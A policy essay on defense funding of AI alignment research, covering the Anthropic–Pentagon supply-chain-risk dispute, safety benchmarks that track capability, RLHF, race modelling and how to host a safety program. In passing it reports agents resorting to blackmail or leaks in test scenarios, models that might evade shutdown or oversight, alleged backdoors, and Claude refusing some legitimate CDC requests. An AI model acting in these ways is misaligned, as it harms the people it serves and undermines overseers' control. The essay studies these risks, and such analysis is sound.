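American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had a top secret facility clearance and, from July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

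In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve the objection about reliability, but they would make the gap in surveillance law more serious.

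On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

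Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, even activity unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The statute he cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 because of worries about the global technology market.

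The justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office oversees DARPA. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on March 4 he sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

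Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's possible financial losses against interference with how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

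On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. By then the government had backed away from the allegation about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

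The Washington court, however, upheld the designation under the other law on September 25 by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government can't use the law to blacklist a contractor for openly setting limits and honestly enforcing them.

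So one designation is unlawful and a parallel one stands. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A victory might come too late to change much at the Pentagon. Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported in September that the department was already deploying other advanced models tuned for military use.

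### Aligned to whom?

An aligned system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. This definition becomes unclear when the designer and the user want different things, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful uses. Few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to decide which missions its planes could fly. Refusals can also come at a bad time. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency's suppliers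 to fix the problem.

The case against leaving everything to the operator is that the operator could misuse the model. A model that carried out every lawful instruction would be well aligned by DARPA's standard, but officials could still use it for forms of surveillance that Congress never considered. It could also help the leader of a coup, the last of the dangers Katzke and Futerman described. The public neither designs nor operates such a model but has an interest in how it behaves.

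Much alignment research would be useful no matter who controls the system, since a method for detecting hidden goals works the same way in an army as in a hospital. But researchers also need to study when a system should refuse, who may overrule it, and how it should respond to an order that may be illegal. A department that has just punished a supplier for setting limits is unlikely to be eager to fund that work.

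The dispute also changed how officials and judges talked about a technical problem. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Alignment researchers say much the same about every large model, so replacing Claude with another company's model doesn't make the military's AI more predictable. Michael's memo treated hidden biases and changes in a model's behavior as reasons to distrust one supplier, but they are better reasons to test every supplier's models.

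Developers do much of the testing that shows what their models can't safely do. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so a rival that finds a similar weakness might hesitate to write it into a contract. People who care about defense also supported Anthropic in the dispute. Former secretaries of the armed services filed a brief on its side, as did the Foundation for American Innovation, which had published Hammond's plan for a Manhattan Project.

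### Does talk of a race lower military standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and existential risk has weakened the safety standards for military AI. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early formal methods for deciding how much risk from a new technology a society should accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Engineers could estimate the deaths, but Starr thought that in a democracy they should not decide how many were acceptable. The United States worked out its nuclear safety limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason for a race with China to excuse it from doing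 the same for AI.

Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organizations have filled the gap with their own judgments, and have used China and speculative catastrophes to justify taking more risk. They call part of this "safety revisionism", in which AI developers borrow established safety terms and loosen their meaning. In safety engineering, for example, a safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so a developer's safety case for one may show much less. A defense official who hears the term could easily assume that someone has done the usual engineering checks.

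Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that AI is safe enough once it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They expect lower standards to damage national security itself, since adversaries could exploit insecure models and unreliable ones could cause deadly errors. Civilian regulators sometimes follow military standards, so the damage could spread to systems the public uses every day.

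Hegseth's memo, nine months later, fits the part of their argument about arms races, because it describes military AI as a race and treats testing as an obstacle. It fits the part about existential risk less well. The memo doesn't mention existential risk, and in its section on responsible AI, Hegseth promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with realism. Ordinary military competition seems enough to explain the memo.

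Anthropic is an awkward example for both sides. It is well known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, yet it told the Pentagon, as a traditional safety engineer might have, that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But it had also offered the same technology for intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, with no publicly agreed limit on how often the model could fail.

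The usual reply to worries about military priorities is that armed forces need reliable systems more than almost anyone else, because a targeting system that misunderstands an instruction may kill the soldiers it is supposed to protect. DARPA makes a similar argument for AI Forge, which is meant for systems that operate in life-or-death situations and have to pass rigorous certification. Khlaaf and Myers West partly support this reply, since they want the Pentagon to apply its own established rules to AI. Under one of those rules, a standard called MIL-STD-882, engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the rest.

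Militaries need reliable systems, but reliability doesn't cover every risk. A commander will soon notice a drone that often misses its target, but a failure that happens once in a million missions may not appear until the military has deployed thousands of systems. A system that carries out an unlawful order has not malfunctioned. Without outside direction, a defense agency will probably first fund research on the failures that spoil missions.

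Alignment researchers argued about these priorities when AE Studio announced AICRAFT, its DARPA pilot, on an online forum. The case against taking part is that a method for keeping an AI agent on task could also make a weapon more effective, and the researcher would have no control over how the Pentagon used it. More military money could also draw a small field toward the military's problems. The case for taking part is that AICRAFT offers engineers to people whose ideas existing funders won't support, and that the military will use AI agents whether or not alignment researchers help make them safer.

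A researcher's decision to take part might reasonably depend on whether the results will be public. If they are, civilian developers also benefit, and they would lose something if the researcher refused. If the Pentagon can keep the results to itself, the objection to taking part is much stronger. AE Studio's call for applicants did not make clear whether the results would be public.

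## Can defense-funded safety research end up advancing capabilities?

If AE Studio's engineers publish what they learn, civilian developers can use it to make AI safer, but also to build more powerful products. Safety money can miss its purpose in several ways. A method might make models more useful, so that companies build and sell more of them. It might remove the reason for keeping a model out of weapons or surveillance, even if the model gets no more capable. Or officials might spend the money on something else after Congress has approved it.

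### A safety method that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also advanced capabilities. A person picks the better of two outputs from a model, and a second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This lets them teach behavior that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

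*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which safety researchers helped write, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to video games and simulated robots. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the American minimum wage. OpenAI later used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's reaction to that work, pointed out that a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion, and said this should interest people who cared only about capabilities. OpenAI also used RLHF for ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the method became central to commercial chatbots.

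Researchers disagree about how much safety work on RLHF sped up AI. In a discussion of the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and gave RLHF most of the credit. But ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model than the original GPT-3 and a free, simple chat page. The essay's author, who had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have adopted RLHF or something equally good without help from safety researchers. Companies probably would have found a similar method eventually, but safety researchers may well have made that happen sooner.

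The people who developed RLHF for safety were sincere, and the method did make models less likely to produce toxic answers. So a funder can't rule out a boost to capabilities by checking that applicants have good intentions.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A funder could instead look at results, usually scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and calculated the single score that best captured the differences between the models. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100%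 means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
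| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | It avoids seeking power in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

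The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The MT-Bench result helps explain RLHF's commercial success, because people prefer competent answers and a model trained to give answers they prefer has to become more competent.

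The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 20.1%. A team could train a larger model, get a much better Brier score, and describe that as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and name grant applications as one of its causes. A defense program with a large new budget would give researchers more reason to do it.

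These correlations show that a developer can raise many safety scores simply by building a more capable model, not that safety research causes capabilities to advance. Some of those scores may measure real safety properties, but those properties will probably improve as models become more capable, so a safety funder would do better to pay for something else. The study left out transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it is most relevant to adversarial robustness among DARPA's three AI Forge subjects. Scores on some older robustness tests correlated closely with capability, but scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks did not.

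Later studies have found a similar mixture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. More capable models did worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behavior. Benchmarks described as measuring the same safety property often ranked the models differently, so a funder who asks only for a better "refusal" score may not know what improvement they are paying for.

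Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Among the first 21 models, those with more knowledge were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behavior). This weakened to −0.16 across 40 models, so it may not be a general pattern. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model judges whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. DARPA gives its programs mid-term and final "exams", and a manager who chose R-Judge as an exam could have passed a method that did nothing.

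*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found repeated reports of agents that recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway, so a more knowledgeable agent would not necessarily behave better. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found a variant of DeepSeek's V3.2 model more vulnerable than the base version and attributed this to stronger reasoning, though two versions of one model are weak evidence. Companies' safety training matters too: Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers could be about equally capable and still differ in safety. If a safety program ends up paying for capabilities,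 the public can't count on those capabilities to make AI safer later.

### AE Studio's "military-grade" argument

Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, the company that runs AICRAFT, considers the overlap with capabilities a selling point. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) argues against the idea of an "alignment tax", the performance or speed that developers supposedly give up to make AI safer. He thinks politicians imagine delays and lost markets when they hear "safety", but will pay for alignment once they see it as a competitive advantage.

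Rosenblatt's main comparison is with the F-16. Military leaders at first dismissed its designers' emphasis on light weight and agility as naive, but the plane outperformed heavier fighters. Air forces around the world then bought it for its performance in combat, whether or not they shared the designers' theories. Rosenblatt says AI companies likewise use RLHF because they can't compete without it. If an alignment method costs too much at first, he expects investment to make it cheaper, as it did for precision-guided weapons.

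Rosenblatt wants the government to offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods. He would also use AI agents for alignment research and require computing centers on federal land to reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D".

In the Wall Street Journal article *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) complained that the Pentagon was buying "raw AI firepower" without a comparable investment in making it steerable and secure. They wrote that long autonomous operations require systems that keep stable goals, reason in ways people can follow, resist manipulation and can't get around a shutdown command. They therefore wanted major defense contracts to set aside computing power for alignment. They also claimed that "alignment research accelerates AI capabilities", that Beijing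 understands this, and that whoever solves these problems will win the race. By July 2026, AE Studio's *Media & writing* summarized another of the company's articles with the claim that winning the race and making AI safe "are the same problem".

Rosenblatt supports the performance claim with ten papers. Some fit it well, such as one in which a small model corrected a larger model's answers and made them both more helpful and less harmful. But four of the ten mainly report better mathematics, commonsense reasoning or planning. In one of these, models trained for about an hour to criticize wrong solutions matched competitors that needed 140 times as much computing power. Ren and colleagues would count mathematics as capability. Another paper aims to reduce the alignment tax of RLHF, which suggests that the tax exists. Rosenblatt picked the papers as examples, so they can't show how often alignment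 research improves performance, and he accepts that not every technique will.

AE Studio also wrote a version for alignment researchers, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, which uses solar power as its analogy instead of the fighter plane. It warns that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", and that more capable models may get better at escaping oversight. The military version omits this warning, though defense officials probably need it more than alignment researchers do. One reader of the solar version asked whether the government could tell alignment work from capabilities work that companies had relabeled to get subsidies.

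The stronger the argument that alignment research makes models better, the weaker the case that funding it favors safety over capability. If an alignment method makes models much better, companies already have a reason to pay for it, and government money mostly helps better models arrive sooner. Rosenblatt and Berg partly recognize this, since they say the government should fund problems that companies neglect as commercially unimportant. Their two arguments are compatible only for research that the military values and ordinary customers don't. A shutdown command that a system can't get around might qualify, because few people would pay extra for it in a chatbot but a commander might insist on it in a drone. This category is much narrower than "alignment", but a request to Congress to fund it would be more convincing.

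AE Studio's work with Anthropic may be another example. It aims to confine a model's dangerous knowledge to separate modules that developers can switch off. A company could then release a model that is good at ordinary biology but not at making weapons. The method would clearly make public models safer, but a military customer might prefer to leave the modules on.

### Research that clears the way for deployment

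A safety method can increase danger without making a model more capable if it leads people to use the model in more places. DARPA expects its AI Forge program to widen the use of AI and regards this as a benefit. The program's stated hypothesis is that research on interpretability, control and robustness "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". DARPA talks of closing a "mission-ready AI gap" and tells AI companies that the work will help prepare future national security systems for high-stakes missions.

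Faster adoption is good if the systems are safe enough, but there is a danger that use will grow faster than safety improves. Suppose a model that helps identify targets makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, and the military uses it 10,000 times a year, resulting in ten serious mistakes. A new control method then cuts the rate to one in 10,000, and commanders trust the model enough to use it 500,000 times a year. Each use is ten times safer, but the number of serious mistakes rises to 50 a year. This might still be an improvement if the people who used to do the work would have made more than 50.

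Surveillance can do harm even when the system works perfectly. Better control would help an agency search more private messages with fewer errors, but it would not limit whose messages the agency searched. Making Claude more reliable would therefore answer Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but not its objection to mass surveillance.

Hegseth is willing to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. If officials are going to deploy systems with or without better alignment, safety research won't make them deploy much faster. But the Pentagon also has less reason to pay for that research, which weakens Rosenblatt's argument that military needs will produce the money. Offices may differ, though. DARPA is willing to pay for control research, and some commanders may wait for the results.

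### Does a project favor safety?

Differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, because a way to control a powerful system is far more useful a year before anyone builds the system than a year after. The principle allows safety research to have some effect on capabilities, as nearly all of it does. Ren and colleagues use a narrower version, "differential safety progress", for technical improvements that help safety disproportionately.

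A usable test for a defense-funded project is whether it improves safety more than it speeds the deployment of systems that remain unsafe. The targeting example fails this test because the error rate fell tenfold while use grew fiftyfold. If use had grown only fivefold, mistakes would have fallen from ten a year to five, and the project would have passed. This arithmetic holds only if the mistakes are equally bad. If commanders moved the model from sorting photographs to choosing targets, even a small increase in use could do more harm than the method prevented.

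Nobody will have exact figures in advance, but a reviewer can make a reasonable guess by asking a few things:

- Does the safety measure improve when the underlying model stays the same?
- Would a company have paid for the work within a year or two anyway?
- Which uses is the military holding back from because of the problem the project would fix?
- What could still go wrong in those uses?

Funding a test for hidden goals seems worthwhile if a bad result can stop a deployment, but much less so if officials use the test only to approve systems. AI Forge's challenge on continual learning is a doubtful case. It would improve the security of systems that keep changing after they are tested, but it would also make the military more willing to use them. Interpretability research is hard to judge because a researcher who understands how a model works may also see how to improve it.

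The answer can also change over time. RLHF would probably have passed in 2017, when researchers were using it to train simulated robots and its commercial value was hard to see. By 2022, companies were using it to bring chatbots to market, and a funder would have had good reason to reconsider. DARPA's short programs make this fairly easy because the agency can reassess the work before paying for the next stage.

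### When the money goes elsewhere

Even a project that passes the test does no good if it loses its funding. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Pentagon identified about $8 billion in research and development money that it could use to pay troops, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Here's Why the Pentagon Says It Can Pay Troops with Money Intended* (2025) explains that this money was easy to reach because research funds last for two years and these were still "unobligated", meaning Congress had provided them but the Pentagon had not yet committed them to a contract.

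The Pentagon actually used $6.5 billion to pay troops during the shutdown, according to Barchart's *Trump Administration Taps $6.5 Billion to Cover Troop Pay Amid Government Shutdown*. That is about one and a half times DARPA's whole budget for 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Orders Pentagon to Pay Troops Despite Shutdown* (2025) called the President's order politically popular but legally dubious. Bertuca's *Pentagon transfers $8B in R&D funds to pay troops amid government shutdown* (2025) reported that it was still unclear on the day troops were paid which research programs had lost money. Two weeks later the White House planned to divert another $5.3 billion, including $1.4 billion from research accounts, according to Bertuca's *White House raiding reconciliation funds and DOD weapons accounts to pay troops*.

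There is no sign that any of this money came from AI safety programs, and it went to soldiers' pay rather than weapons. But the episode shows that the executive branch can move research money within days. The programs slowest to award contracts are the most exposed, because their money can be redirected until a contract is signed. AI Forge, for example, went more than a year without visibly awarding anything.

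A transfer of this size at least gets into the news. But if a program manager gradually shifts an alignment program toward making military agents faster, the budget line's name and total stay the same, and Congress may not notice the change.

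## Under what conditions would the extra money be worth the hazards?

Even if every dollar stays with alignment research, the research has to reduce the danger by more than the campaign for the money increases it. The two-team race model gives a rough idea of how much that might be. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a national security campaign raises hostility between countries, or how much safety a million dollars buys.

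### A break-even example

When the lead was 0.4, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.5 and raised the risk of disaster from 20% to 50%. Advocates might cause such a rise if they sought the money by presenting AI as a contest with China.

Now suppose the money pays for research that makes skipped precautions less dangerous. A winning team with safety s then causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s) instead of 1 − s. Here k is the share of the danger that remains, from 0 if the research removes all of it to 1 if it removes none. Armstrong and colleagues did not include k.

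If the teams behave as before, the leader's safety stays at 0.5 and the risk is 0.5k. The risk returns to 20% when k = 0.4, so the research has to remove 60% of the danger just to undo the harm from the campaign.

But the teams may not behave as before, because the runner-up has more reason to cut corners once doing so is less dangerous. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is [1 − k(1 − s)](1 − e), where e is enmity. If it overtakes by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.4, its payoff is about 1 − k(1 − s + 0.4). The two are equal when s = 1 − 1/k + 0.4/e, and if the leader's safety is any higher, the runner-up does better by overtaking. So as k falls, the leader's safety falls too, until it reaches 0.4, the size of the lead. It stops there because a runner-up with no precautions left to drop can't catch up any further. When enmity is 0.8, the leader reaches this floor as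 soon as k is below about 0.91. The risk is then 0.6k, so the research now has to remove two-thirds of the danger (k = 1/3) to bring the risk down to 20%.

If enmity stays at 0.5 and the teams don't respond, the risk is 0.2k, so any improvement is a gain. If they do respond, the leader's safety still ends up at 0.4 once k is below about 0.71, and the break-even point is again one-third.

| Danger that remains (k) | Enmity 0.5, same behavior | Enmity 0.8, same behavior | Enmity 0.5, teams respond | Enmity 0.8, teams respond |
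|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| 1/3 | 7% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

Hostility matters a great deal if the teams keep their precautions. If they instead relax their precautions in full response to the lower danger, that can do as much harm as the hostility. In that case, removing a fifth of the danger would raise the risk from 20% to 36% even if nobody became more hostile.

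Assuming a full response is probably too pessimistic, because each team would have to know the exact lead and exactly how much the research helped. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players adjusted to their opponent's previous move, but that shows how they respond to a rival's conduct, not to better safety methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supports the pessimistic columns. In its model, two firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low and stop racing when it is high. By lowering the risk, good safety research could therefore prolong a race that would otherwise have stopped.

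The extended model also supports keeping the new method secret if the team that has it is certain to stay ahead. When only the leader can use the method, the runner-up's own shortcuts remain just as dangerous, so it has less to lose by letting a safer leader win. The leader can then take more precautions. At an enmity of 0.8, the method would need to remove only about 55% of the danger. But with several companies in two countries near the front, nobody can be certain that the team with the secret will stay ahead, and fewer people would be looking for flaws in a secret method.

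Which column applies depends on the size of the program. A university program like AI Forge is unlikely to make China noticeably more hostile, so it needs a much smaller benefit to justify its hazards than a government project to build AGI would.

### Who should run the program?

The host institution affects how much money is available and what conditions come with it. DARPA can start quickly and could spend tens of millions of dollars a year from its existing budget, but it also drops subjects quickly, as it did with biological warfare defense. AI Forge, which DARPA developed jointly with the National Science Foundation, is a partial compromise. A forum of companies, universities and government agencies is supposed to choose and manage the projects, so the military is not the only judge. But the program's declared purpose is AI for national security, and the companies in the forum have products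 to sell.

The Energy Department's laboratories could absorb far more money. The Federation of American Scientists memo on CAISI+ estimates that the computing center at Oak Ridge costs about $200–300 million a year to run, and that a standard supercomputing facility costs $400–600 million to build. The laboratories also have the secure buildings and cleared staff that an agency would need to hold model weights. Oak Ridge does a lot of open science, while Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons. Most of the laboratories have lasted for decades and have defenders in Congress, so a program there would be hard to cut, even if it turned into a capabilities program.

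A civilian agency is more independent of the military but attracts less money. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would put CAISI into law at $20 million a year through 2032. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. Being civilian has not protected CAISI from the White House, as the pause in its public reports showed. The NSF has a longer tradition of peer review and open publication, and would be better suited to awarding research grants than to testing secret models.

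An international fund would be the most open. The Alignment Project comes closest, although it is run by a British government body, the UK AI Security Institute. It offers each research project up to £1 million, and sometimes more, and the institute lists advisers from American and Canadian universities. It has many backers, so it could continue if one left. But defense ministries seldom pay for research they can't direct, and the American government currently has little interest in sharing such work with China.

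| Host | Likely scale | Openness | Independence from military users | Political durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Tens of millions of dollars a year without a new budget | Good for code in AI Forge; unclear for papers | Low; somewhat better with the NSF as a partner | Strong agency, short programs |
| Energy Department laboratories | Hundreds of millions, much of it for computing | Good at science laboratories, poor at weapons laboratories | Mixed | High, perhaps too high |
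| Civilian science or standards agency | $10–20 million for CAISI; more through NSF grants if Congress agreed | High for NSF grants; CAISI has stopped publishing | High on paper, but the White House can redirect CAISI | Low for CAISI |
| International fund | Tens of millions | High | High | Moderate; depends on several governments and donors |

These ratings are judgments based on a few examples, and the longest-running AI example is about three years old. They suggest that the host with the most money is rarely the one safety researchers would choose. Congress can put the money in the defense budget but let civilians decide who gets it.

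### Safeguards and how they fail

In 1992 Congress gave the Army $210 million for breast cancer research, because budget rules made it hard to move defense money to civilian agencies. On the advice of the Institute of Medicine, the Army adopted a two-stage review. Outside scientists judge the quality of each proposal, then a second panel, which includes patients, picks the projects that best fit the program's goals. Supporters did not have to present breast cancer as a national security threat to get the money. Advocates for AI alignment research could ask for the same arrangement and perhaps avoid much of the talk of an AI race.

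The program has a protected budget line, a sum that Congress sets aside for one purpose, which is meant to stop officials from spending safety money on something else. Breast cancer research has kept its line for more than thirty years, but in 2025 Congress cut the Army's whole group of medical research programs from about $1.5 billion to $650 million in a year-long continuing resolution. A protected line also doesn't stop a manager from changing the research under the same name.

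Civilian peer review guards against that kind of drift, and against military priorities more generally. But alignment is a small field, so many qualified reviewers will know the applicants or be applicants themselves. Panels also tend to prefer familiar ideas, which is why DARPA lets its managers skip peer review. A program could have a panel award most of its money and let a manager spend a smaller share on risky projects.

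The existing safeguard against secrecy is NSDD-189, a policy that keeps basic research unrestricted. It has been in force since 1985, but it protects a project less as the work moves toward military use. Congress could strengthen it by writing the rule into the law that creates a safety program.

Publication by default goes further. The researcher may publish unless an official gives a specific reason not to within a set time, so the burden is on the official. AI Forge's open-source license does something similar for code. A dispute over bird flu research showed the danger of not agreeing in advance on what to withhold. In late 2011, after the NIH had paid for experiments that made the virus spread between ferrets, an American biosecurity panel asked two journals to withhold details. It changed its mind a few months later, and both journals published. A safety program should decide before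 it makes a grant which details, such as working exploits, will stay private. Otherwise officials will improvise exceptions, and a nervous agency may make many of them.

Allowing foreigners to take part widens the pool of talent and lets rivals see that a safety program is really about safety. In 1992 the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up a center in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. It worked for years, but Russia withdrew in 2015, after relations had collapsed, and the center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. This suggests that foreign participation tends to fail when it would be most useful. It also carries a real risk of theft, which is a good reason to keep foreign partners away from model weights, but not to exclude them from studying small open models.

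Reports to Congress and end dates are meant to keep programs from outliving their purpose. The plan for CAISI+ includes an end date, an audit and a National Academies study of the quality of the center's science. The study is the best of the three, because auditors can confirm that an agency ran its tests without knowing whether the tests meant anything. End dates don't reliably end programs. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. It also often funds programs whose authorization has expired. End dates can do harm too, since a university won't hire for a program that may end. The sensible compromise is to let the program expire but guarantee the grants it has already made.

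Publication and foreign participation are the only safeguards on this list that would do much to limit the race, and neither would reassure Beijing about a secret project to build AGI. Such a project would need at least Hastings-Woodhouse's board with a legal veto, and nobody has tried such a board.

### Are there better arguments for the money?

Advocates could reduce the hazard at its source by arguing from public safety instead of national security, which also seems to do better with voters. In June, pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). "National-security testing" of the most capable models got the least support, 59%. Mandatory safety testing before release got 71%, and mandatory standards got 78% when the alternative was no regulation. Republicans liked national-security testing more than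 Democrats did (65% to 56%), but more Republicans (72%) supported mandatory safety testing.

The questions differed in more than framing. A mandatory test is a different policy from a security test, and people choosing between two options answer differently from people judging one. The poll still gives some reason to doubt that security language is necessary to win over Republicans.

The public is also less worried about losing a race than politicians often assume. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, describes an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom chose stricter rules even if China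 might take the lead.

But Americans do care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly fits the White House's view of AI as a race. Support for American autonomous weapons rises from 39% to 53% when Gallup asks people to suppose that other countries build them first. Safety advocates who remind voters of foreign weapons may therefore raise support for American ones.

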